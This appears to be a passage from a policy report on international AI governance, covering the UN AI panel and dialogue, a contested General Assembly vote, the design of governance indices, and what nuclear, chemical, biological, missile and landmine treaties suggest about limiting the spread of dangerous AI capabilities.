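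One of the seven subjects the resolution lists for the Dialogue is safe and trustworthy AI. Two others are developing open-source software, open data and open AI models, and helping developing countries build up high-performance computing. There are good reasons for these two, since a country that can run a model on its own machines doesn't depend on a foreign company for the AI its health service uses. But open models are also the main way AI capabilities reach people no developer would accept as customers. The Dialogue could therefore achieve its aims while more people became able to misuse AI.

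### One report and one meeting

Both bodies have met their first deadlines. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report in July. Governments discussed it at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

On cyberattacks, the Panel reports that the best models' success rate on CyberGym rose from 22.6 percent to 83.1 percent in a year. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws across 1,507 tasks. The Panel also reports that Firefox developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with help from advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It notes that AI developers had restricted access to the models with these abilities.

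These figures measure how capable the best models are, and the Firefox one measures defence, but none of them measures how widely those capabilities have spread. To measure that, the Panel would have to record when the first freely downloadable model reached 83.1 percent on the same test. This would be easy to add to next year's report and would give governments a shared figure for the download gap. Nothing in the Panel's mandate prevents this, because the models are civilian products.

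The Panel is more cautious about biology. It reports that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but lists the extent of the risk among the questions science can't yet answer. It doesn't cover military misuse of biology and chemistry. This exclusion is awkward in practice, because the same model could help a terrorist and a state weapons programme with the same step, and the Panel is allowed to study only the terrorist's use.

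It also lists the effectiveness of governance instruments as an evidence gap. The Panel, which governments set up to inform AI governance, compiled an inventory of company, national and international instruments and found "thin" evidence that they work in the real world. One of the briefs it is considering would cover this subject. The others it names cover topics such as the environment, child safety and financial markets. None is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the list is open-ended.

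The Dialogue's main product so far is the co-chairs' summary. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the meeting, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, capacity building, human rights, children and international cooperation. Governments don't negotiate or sign a chairs' summary, so it doesn't commit them to anything.

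Even the attendance figures differ, with CADE reporting delegations from 163 countries and other sources reporting 170 or more. Either figure shows wide interest. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) gives further evidence of that interest. It reports that the General Assembly's president said at the end of the leaders' debate in September that 128 of the 194 delegations had raised AI, compared with five four years earlier, and that more had spoken about it than about climate change or human rights. This 25-fold rise in speeches mentioning AI shows that many more governments now think the subject is worth mentioning.

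The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report is due to inform it, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. It would be a sign of progress if the "common understandings" there named any capability that developers should test for before release, because the UN would then have moved from discussing AI to agreeing on something that an outsider could later check.

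### What 57 countries objected to

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, passed a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. On either count, fewer than half of the countries that took part voted in favour. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

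Little in the draft looks objectionable at first sight. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and deals with support for the Panel and the Dialogue. One of its 13 points provides for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft.

Delegates' stated objections were about procedure and emphasis. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had discussed the substance. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland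 also voted against the text.

Russia denied that the draft duplicated existing work. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the vote as pitting Western governments looking for excuses to delay against countries that want to build their digital future without dictates from a few states and corporations. His account is partisan, but the complaint about exclusion has support beyond Russia's allies. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real say in making the rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

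None of these reported objections concerned weapons. A comparison with the Geneva talks of the same month shows that the vote is a poor guide to who supports or opposes limits on dangerous AI.

| Country | Civilian AI draft, November 2026 | Rules on autonomous weapons, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Introduced it | Had "negotiate" and "prohibitions" removed from the mandate |
| United States | Against | Opposed negotiating binding rules |
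| Ireland and New Zealand | Against | Co-sponsored a proposal to negotiate a protocol |
| Mexico | In favour | Co-sponsored the same proposal |

A scorecard that gave countries a point for each vote in favour of "AI governance" would rank Russia above Ireland. All four combinations of yes and no occur in this small group, so a country's vote on one subject is almost useless for predicting its vote on the other. The total on one subject doesn't predict the total on the other either. The First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons, which called for considerably more from governments, got 163 votes in favour a few weeks earlier.

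### Three ways to score a country

Votes and signatures measure single events, while composite indices combine dozens of indicators, from yes-or-no questions about laws to patent counts. Three of these indices show how much the result depends on what their designers chose to count.

| | AGILE Index 2024 | Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | World Internet Conference 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Whether governance keeps up with AI development | Responsible AI, from a human rights perspective | Readiness for risks from the most capable AI |
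| Structure | 39 indicators, 18 dimensions, 4 pillars | 38 indicators, 5 dimensions, 3 pillars, plus a penalty | 22 indicators, 6 dimensions |
| Sources | Counts of papers, patents, firms and incidents; checks on laws; attitudes to AI | Evidence from a network of researchers, plus other organisations' data | Public information up to 31 August 2026 |
| Countries | 14 | Worldwide | 24 |
| Meant as a ranking? | Yes, with four tiers | Partly | No |

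*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scores countries on four pillars: level of AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. The United States came first with 72.3 points out of 100, followed by China with 68.5 and Singapore with 66.4. South Africa came last with 34.4.

The weights matter a great deal here, and judging by the published averages, each of the four pillars seems to count for a quarter of the total score. The nine high-income countries average 58, 65, 72 and 44 on the pillars. The plain mean of those numbers is 59.75, and the mean of the nine total scores is 59.8. For the five middle-income countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), the corresponding means are 46.5 and 46.3.

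A quarter of a country's governance score therefore comes from the size of its AI sector, measured by publications, patents, data centres, supercomputers, investment and start-ups. Without that pillar, the gap between the two groups shrinks from about 13 points to about 8. Zeng and colleagues include development because they think governance should match it. That principle is sensible, but adding the two together doesn't test whether they match. A country with a large AI industry and weak rules can get the same total as one with a small industry and strong rules, even though the first has the bigger problem by their own principle.

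The name "Effectiveness" also overstates what the fourth pillar measures. The pillar covers AI skills, public and business attitudes, the gender balance among researchers, open models and datasets, papers on AI governance, and projects that serve the UN's development goals. China leads with 82 points, followed by India with 66. None of these indicators shows whether a rule changed what a company did, so the pillar doesn't measure an outcome in the sense used for the tanker rules.

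*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on whether governments do what they promise. Seventeen of its indicators cover policies on subjects such as children's rights, human oversight, impact assessments and public procurement, and evidence that governments are acting on them. A second pillar covers the work of civil society groups. A third uses existing datasets to measure background conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity.

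The index's most unusual feature is that it takes points off a country's final score if researchers find evidence that the government itself uses AI systems that pose an "unacceptable risk". This stops a government from offsetting its agencies' use of such systems with a well-written ethics policy. The methodology also includes a test of how far the results depend on the designers' modelling choices, which any serious index should have.

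Adeleke and colleagues derive their indicators largely from the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics. In their table matching the two, the row for "Development & International Cooperation" is blank. Their global index therefore has no indicator for how countries work together on AI. It can't serve as evidence of progress in international governance, though it may still be useful for comparing national policies.

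The newest of the three comes from a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), most of the 24 countries look relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical safety and testing, in verification and compliance, and in accountability. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements in each of three areas: reporting incidents and near misses; controlling how AI is deployed; and governing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

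Those results fit the distinction between outputs and outcomes. Governments find it easier to create an office than to get it to carry out tests. The assessment relies on public information, though, so it could miss secret testing by a security agency. Several contributors, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax, also develop AI. Qiao and colleagues ask readers not to treat the results as a ranking, and the same caution should apply to all three projects.

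The indices can even score incident reporting in opposite ways. The AGILE Index treats a large number of documented AI incidents as part of a harder governance environment, while Qiao and colleagues treat a working incident-reporting system as a strength. A country that started to publish every AI accident could therefore fall on the first scorecard and rise on the second without becoming any more or less safe.

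### A change of weights that reverses the order

Suppose an index has two parts, one for laws and institutions and one for testing and incident reporting. Country A has many laws but does little testing. Country B does reasonably well on both parts. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Laws and institutions | Testing and reporting | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 40 and 60 percent |
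|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| Country B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 63 |

Country A scores 30 points higher than country B on laws and 25 points lower on testing. A ranks higher with equal weights, but B ranks higher if testing counts for 60 percent, even though neither country has changed anything. A leads only when the weight on laws, *w*, satisfies 30*w* > 25(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be greater than 5/11, or about 45 percent. The designers would have to justify giving laws 50 percent rather than 40, and they rarely have a good reason for the choice.

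The method of combining the scores can have the same effect. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, while a geometric average, which for two scores is the square root of their product, penalizes uneven scores. With equal weights, the geometric average is 60 for A and about 62 for B, so B again ranks higher. This method is arguably better for safety, since a law against releasing dangerous models doesn't help much if nobody can tell which models are dangerous.

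Changing an index's weights cannot make up for a missing indicator. If Country A also forbids companies to publish models that give substantial help with biological weapons, while Country B lets them publish anything, neither country's score will change unless the index has an indicator for such rules. For the spread of dangerous capabilities, such omissions are a bigger problem than the exact weights.

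### What the counts leave out

The treaty, the UN documents and the scorecards have nearly the same blind spot.

| Instrument or score | Military AI | Closest it comes to the spread of a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Excludes defence and lets parties exempt national security | Parties must consider whether some uses need a ban |
| UN Panel's 2026 report | Excluded | Hacking scores of the best models |
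| UN Global Dialogue | Excluded | Open models as a subject for discussion |
| Second Committee draft, 2026 | Excluded | None reported |
| AGILE Index | No indicator | Number of open models and datasets released |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | No indicator specifically on it | Penalty for governments' own use of unacceptable systems |
| World Internet Conference assessment | Excluded | Whether a country has arrangements for governing open-source AI |

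The AGILE Index counts the release of influential open models as a sign of effective governance, so a country's score could rise if one of its companies published a model able to plan cyberattacks, even though this would increase proliferation risk. The indicator is a fair measure of openness, since most open models are harmless and many are very useful.

The World Internet Conference assessment comes closest to addressing proliferation risk. Qiao and colleagues list the proliferation of dangerous capabilities among the catastrophic risks, and they recommend testing for such capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. Their readiness indicators measure whether a country has arrangements in place, which doesn't show how much proliferation risk it poses, since a country with excellent arrangements could still be the source of a dangerous model that others download, and a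 country with none could produce no models.

None of the seven tracks how many states or groups can obtain a particular capability, or how long that capability takes to reach them. The omission is reasonable, because the Council of Europe has no authority over defence and there is no particular reason to include drone counts in a human rights index.

### Groundwork for limits on weapons

Supporters of civilian governance can fairly reply that a limit on a dangerous capability needs shared tests (like those of the safety institutes), qualified people to run them, and a channel for reporting what goes wrong. Work on incident reporting, evaluation and standards builds all three. It is also much easier to agree on than a weapons treaty, because no government has to discuss its own arsenal.

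The gaps researchers have found strengthen this argument. The Panel reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and it calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". Qiao and colleagues propose coordinated testing that would produce comparable results, and checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments. If governments agreed to stop the release of models above some threshold for biological uplift, most of them could not tell whether a given model exceeded it.

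Nuclear governance also offers a precedent, in which a civilian body with technical staff became very useful once states had agreed on a limit. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, largely to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the agency's inspectors the job of checking that states without nuclear weapons did not build them.

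But the agency had a role in safeguards from the start, whereas the General Assembly has restricted the UN Panel to non-military questions. Groundwork can also fail to lead to anything further. Shared tests can be used to justify a release as easily as to prevent one, and help with computing and skills gives more people the means to use whatever becomes available. The 2025 resolution does not oblige any government to act on the Panel's findings.

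The reply is most convincing for cyberattacks and biology, because the danger there comes from ordinary commercial models. A civilian institute can test the product that might spread, and a civilian regulator could stop its release. The reply is much weaker for autonomous weapons. A standard for testing chatbots won't show whether a drone can attack without an operator, and armies buy these weapons from arms manufacturers under defence contracts, which the convention and the UN bodies may not cover.

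The evidence that this groundwork is starting to limit anything would be a government delaying or blocking a model because of a result on a shared test and publishing the reason.

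## What earlier weapons treaties did to the spread of weapons

Researchers have studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) more closely than any other agreement to stop a weapon from spreading. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, so they have more than half a century of state behavior to examine. They still disagree about how much of states' restraint since then is due to the treaty.

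### From a feared twenty-five to nine

In March 1963, when four countries had tested a nuclear bomb, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) credits a "robust nonproliferation regime" with keeping the number there.

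Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and, by most accounts, Israel) had the bomb before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired it later. South Africa also built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

The gap between the 25 nuclear-armed countries Kennedy warned of and the nine that exist is weak evidence that the treaty limited the spread of weapons. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, so he had reason to stress the worst case. Forecasts of that period also relied heavily on which countries could build a bomb, and many of those countries had no plan to. His forecast is therefore a poor estimate of what would have happened without a treaty. In the same decades, the United States also extended military protection to dozens of countries, which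 gave them less reason to want their own bomb.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that only North Korea has ever withdrawn from the treaty and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. If the states that most want a bomb stay out, few members will build one even if the treaty has no effect.

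### Who joins in the first place

A hypothetical example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose 100 states join a treaty and 50 don't, and we know how interested each was in nuclear weapons beforehand.

| Prior interest in the bomb | Members | Members that sought it | Non-members | Non-members that sought it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80 | 4 (5%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Strong | 20 | 8 (40%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
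| All states | 100 | 12 (12%) | 50 | 21 (42%) |

Among states with the same prior interest, members were only 5 or 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to seek the bomb, compared with 30 points in the bottom row. If the 100 members had behaved like non-members with the same interest, 18 of them would have sought the bomb (8 of the 80 less interested states and 10 of the 20 more interested ones). Only 12 did, so the treaty stopped six states, not the thirty that the bottom row alone would suggest.

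Analysts can't tell from a list of ratifications which members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) wanted nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member. Some never wanted the bomb and joined because they gave up nothing by doing so. Others wanted it but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to obtain civilian nuclear technology, and inspectors then made it harder to build one. In a third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it, but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. A government that secretly wants a bomb will also take care to look like the first kind.

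Political scientists have also debated this about treaties in general. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that treaties attracted states that would have complied anyway, and that earlier research had mistaken this screening for constraint. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins reply that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening doesn't disprove constraint. They are right about the logic. For example, the invented treaty above screened heavily and still stopped six states.

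Even a treaty that only screens states, without constraining them, may be somewhat useful. Kaplow (2015) argues that a state's choices among several overlapping institutions together reveal what it wants, and that other governments can act on that information. For example, a country that joins the NPT but refuses stricter inspections gives others a reason to watch it.

### The best estimate of the treaty's effect

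According to CSIS, thirteen earlier statistical studies had examined the link between the treaty and proliferation. Six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address selection directly. Their unit of analysis is the country-year, such as Brazil in 1985. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, based on its observable characteristics. They then paired country-years that were similar on this estimate and other variables, but in which one country had joined and the other had not, and compared conduct across the pairs.

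CSIS reports that countries outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members. It also reports that members were significantly less likely to acquire a bomb.

That is a very large effect, and it is the most credible statistical answer so far. But matching can still only use what researchers can see, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this problem and found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. A weaker one could still account for a good part of the sixfold difference.

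The data are also sparse. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when several secret programmes began and ended, so recoding a few cases can change a study's findings. CSIS concludes that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", an economics term for a question that the available data can't settle by any method of analysis.

Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then pursued weapons anyway, but only North Korea got them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) explains that inspectors at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while inspectors were visiting. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, governments agreed on an Additional Protocol that gave inspectors broader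 rights of access. Baker finds no known major failure of the inspection system in states that have accepted the protocol, although only a few states are known to have tested it.

Iran's case shows how much the inspectors depend on outside help. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an exiled opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear facilities in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, after which Iran gradually stopped complying.

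Together, the statistics and the cases make it likely that the treaty held back some states that would otherwise have tried to acquire the weapons. The sixfold figure is not robust enough to predict the effect of any other agreement.

### Allies, penalties and suppliers

American protection is the most obvious rival explanation. When South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, the United States threatened to reconsider its military support. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. American pressure produced much of both its decision to join and its later restraint, although in a data set it appears simply as a state that joined and then refrained.

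*A Subtle Call to Greatness* extends this to the period after the Cold War. During the Cold War, a state that resisted pressure from one superpower could hope for protection from the other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had more reason and more freedom to press the remaining hold-outs, and in 1995 it secured the treaty's indefinite extension even though many members considered the arrangement unjust. On this account, the treaty was partly a tool of American power, and its success depended on which state was using it.

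The threat of sanctions works best on governments that never start a nuclear weapons programme, and those governments don't appear on a list of sanctioned states. The list consists mostly of states that the threat failed to deter, such as North Korea and Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It is therefore a poor guide to how well sanctions work.

Control of supply is a third possibility. In separate work on civilian nuclear trade, Fuhrmann cites the finding that countries receiving nuclear aid are more likely to pursue and acquire weapons. This is a problem for the NPT, which promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. In 1974, India tested its first bomb, made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming a group to coordinate their controls.

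The link between aid and weapons may also partly reflect which states suppliers chose to help. Fuhrmann, whose data cover more than 2,000 cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000, argues that suppliers favoured allies and the enemies of their enemies. Such states often have dangerous neighbours, so some may have wanted a bomb even without the aid.

These explanations only partly compete with the treaty. Inspectors can't punish anyone themselves, so they report to their agency's board, which can refer a case to the Security Council. The treaty provides the agreed rules that make a breach punishable, but a reported breach would have few consequences if governments were unwilling to impose penalties. A statistical study that controls for sanctions could therefore remove part of the treaty's effect from its estimate.

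### Two hundred and twenty-four studies of treaties

A much broader study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) is more discouraging. It reviewed 224 quantitative studies of what treaties achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable intended effects.

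The review also compared transparency, oversight, complaint procedures and enforcement (such as financial penalties or expulsion) as ways of holding states to account. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman write that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

If that is right, it is bad news for almost every AI agreement governments have made so far. But the review is a weak guide to arms control for several reasons.

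The numbers behind the enforcement finding are small. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the breakdown of the treaties in the review.

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the effect of enforcement reported in the review is based on just two treaties, both environmental. The review includes no enforced security treaty. The advice that penalties would improve security treaties is therefore an extrapolation from other fields, though it may well be correct, and Downs and colleagues reached a similar view through theory.

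The review also left out treaties between only two countries, including the agreements between Washington and Moscow that limited the world's largest arsenals. Some of those agreements had very thorough inspections. The review counted a treaty's own penalties, but the Security Council and individual governments do most nuclear enforcement.

To compare the studies, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Trade researchers have thousands of observations, so even a modest effect can produce a high Z-statistic. But perhaps two dozen countries have ever shown serious interest in nuclear weapons, so a treaty that stopped three of them would matter enormously and could still produce a low one.

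Finally, "no measurable effect" can mean that nobody has measured it well, and Poirier and Hoffman say that some fields are "insufficiently studied". *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, which examines 22 agreements since the First World War, notes that few studies have tried to determine whether they succeeded. Agreements that succeed quietly attract little research, such as the 1921 convention that has kept Finland's Åland Islands demilitarised in peacetime for a century.

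Studies found larger effects when they measured them at signature than after later milestones such as ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing change how governments think, and that this matters more than the later legal steps. Selection explains the pattern equally well, since a government may sign because it has already changed its policy, in which case the early improvement would have occurred without a treaty.

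### A limit agreed among sellers

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a set of export guidelines shared by 35 countries, not a treaty. Seven industrial countries set it up in 1987. The strictest rule covers complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members promise to apply a strong presumption against such sales. The regime has no inspectors, and each government decides on its own export licences.

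The best example of the Missile Technology Control Regime working is the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing in the 1980s with money from Egypt and Iraq and parts from European companies. European governments tightened their export controls, the United States pressed Argentina to stop, and Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s and joined the regime. The controls cut off parts that Argentina could not make itself, but they were not the only cause, because the country was also short of money and had returned to democracy.

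North Korea is the best evidence against the regime's effectiveness. It never joined, and it developed a medium-range missile, the Nodong, from Soviet technology, then sold the design abroad. Pakistan's Ghauri and Iran's Shahab-3 both derive from the Nodong, so a single seller outside the regime supplied two of the countries that its members most wanted to keep from having such missiles.

A supplier agreement can delay buyers who depend on its members, but only until someone else can make the product, and it gives outsiders a commercial reason to do so. The members also have to keep agreeing with each other. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a wider body on exports of arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has been accused of single-handedly blocking updates to its control lists. If members can't update a list, it will gradually stop covering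 the latest technology.

### With inspectors and without

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban whole categories of weapon. The chemical treaty has a permanent organisation with inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The biological treaty has neither and relies on states to report on themselves and consult each other about suspicions.

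The Soviet Union helped to draft the biological treaty, then expanded its secret programme soon after signing. At its height, tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. Wasil and colleagues point out that the convention did not detect the expansion and that defectors revealed it. This is a clear case in which other governments could infer nothing about a state's conduct from its signature.

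Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors watched the destruction, and the last declared weapons were destroyed by July 2023. Their destruction is an outcome in the strict sense, and an outsider can check it. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, which gave states with a chemical industry a practical reason to join.

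Inspections did not prevent cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It gave up 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and then used sarin and chlorine again. Only after these attacks did OPCW investigators establish what had happened and members suspend some of Syria's rights, in 2021. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member used its strongest tool, a short-notice "challenge inspection" that any member can request of any other.

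Wasil and colleagues conclude from such cases that verification is essential. The comparison supports that conclusion, but less firmly than it appears to, because the two treaties were made in different circumstances. The biological treaty dates from the middle of the Cold War. The chemical treaty dates from just after it, when the United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of ageing stocks that were expensive to guard. In 1975, the Soviet Union might well have cheated even on a treaty with inspections.

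States also agree to inspections where inspections are easier to design. War on the Rocks notes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. This, along with disputes over export controls and defensive research, made inspections for biological weapons harder to negotiate. The presence of inspectors is therefore partly a sign that the weapon was easier to control to begin with. This is the same selection effect, applied to a treaty's clauses instead of its members.

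This also helps explain the review's puzzling result that oversight made no difference. Human rights oversight usually means that a committee reads governments' reports about themselves. The review's category is too broad to separate this from the quite different work of an inspector who can take a sample from a storage tank.

### Landmines and the states that stayed out

States negotiated the landmine ban outside the CCW and without the major military powers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often say that the ban changed how even those powers behaved. If they are right, a treaty that the United States and Russia refuse to sign could still slow the spread of autonomous weapons.

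The evidence for the claim is strongest on trade. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and by the 2010s only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Open exports nearly stopped, and several governments outside the treaty, including those of China, India, Israel and Russia, announced limits on exports. This reduced proliferation because countries and armed groups without their own factories found it much harder to buy mines.

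The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines can't have caused the United States to stop exporting them, because those exports ended in 1992. The last large-scale American use of the mines also came before the treaty, in the 1991 Gulf War. The campaign against mines had begun by 1992, so it may have influenced both American policy and the treaty.

War has been a harder test of the mine ban. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the ban. Armed groups without access to factory-made mines have built their own from fertiliser and scrap.

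The ban and the campaign behind it seem to have made mines embarrassing to sell and to use in small wars. The ban has done little to restrain warring states outside the treaty, or members that fear invasion, such as the European states that recently withdrew. Mines were also cheap, and many generals considered them marginal, so the major powers lost little by giving them up in peacetime, whereas few officers now consider autonomous drones marginal.

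### Do failed talks speed up the spread?

The studies above compare members with non-members, or conduct before a treaty with conduct after it. None compares a negotiation that succeeded with one that failed, so none shows that failure or delay raised proliferation. Specialists disagree about whether it does. Scheinman (2021) writes that some in the nuclear field expect the fate of agreements such as the nuclear test ban to influence which states pursue weapons, while others are less sure. Some also worried that the 2019 collapse of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles would lead to backsliding on non-proliferation.

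In the best-known cases, the order of events gives the theory little help.

| Stalled or failed agreement | What happened to the weapons | Problem with blaming the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, adopted in 1996 but never in force | India and Pakistan tested in 1998 | The prospect of a ban was itself a reason to test soon |
| Ban on producing material for bombs, stalled since 1995 | India and Pakistan built well over 150 warheads each | Pakistan has blocked the talks because it wants to keep producing |
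| Inspections for the biological treaty, abandoned in 2001 | The US government accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping weapons programmes | Both countries' work on such weapons began decades earlier |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, ended in 2019 | Russia and the United States fielded new missiles | The United States left because Russia was already violating it |

The nuclear test ban is the most instructive of these treaties. India prepared to test in 1995, while negotiators were working on the ban, and Indian advocates of testing argued that the opportunity would soon close. If an approaching limit can hasten the conduct it is meant to prevent, successful talks carry a risk. The ban still had no legal force after 1998, yet North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion in the following quarter-century. Anyone judging the treaty by whether it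 had entered into force would have considered it a failure throughout that period, even though countries showed unusual restraint.

The production ban shows that a weapons build-up can hold back a treaty. Pakistan has less bomb material than India, and a halt in production would make that disadvantage permanent. Pakistan's build-up therefore explains its veto at least as well as the reverse.

Stalled talks could still do harm that these cases don't show. If the biological weapons talks had succeeded in 2001, inspectors might by now have caught or deterred someone. But losing that benefit would not by itself have made weapons spread faster.

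### Which lessons survive the move to AI

Researchers looking for precedents have mostly studied nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. The differences these works mention most often include AI's basis in software, its speed, the leading role of private companies and the lack of agreement about the danger. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it helps identify methods that won't transfer to AI.

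Four features of a weapon explain much of how the treaties above turned out: whether it needs a scarce material, whether outsiders can see it being made, how closely it is tied to civilian industry, and how easily people can copy it.

| | Scarce material | Visible to outsiders | Separate from civilian industry | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Usually, when states produce the material | Partly | Each bomb needs new material |
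| Chemical weapons | Some key ingredients | Sometimes | Partly | Each batch needs new ingredients |
| Biological weapons | None in large amounts | Rarely | No | Organisms multiply |
| Landmines | None | Mostly after use | Yes | Cheap, but each one has to be made |
| Training a leading AI model | Thousands of advanced chips | Often, from the site and its power supply | No | Each training run needs the chips again |
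| A finished AI model | None | No | No | Instant and almost free |

AI has two rows because training a model and possessing one are so different. Training somewhat resembles the nuclear case. Baker argues that inspecting large chip clusters could be about as manageable as nuclear inspections were, if engineers first develop secure ways to check how a chip has been used without exposing its owner's data. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so he recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can quickly extend.

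That plan is reasonable, but its condition is hard to meet because the methods don't yet exist in a form that states would trust. Hatz also notes, citing other researchers, that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes two problems that civilian use creates for inspections. Military items can be hard to tell from civilian ones, and the technology can be deeply built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the items look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used. Biology has both problems, which is a large part of why the biological weapons treaty still has no inspectors. An article in *War on the Rocks* places large AI computing clusters between the nuclear and biological cases. The clusters are physical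 and conspicuous, but the same cluster can train a translation tool or a hacking tool, and photographs of the building can't show which.

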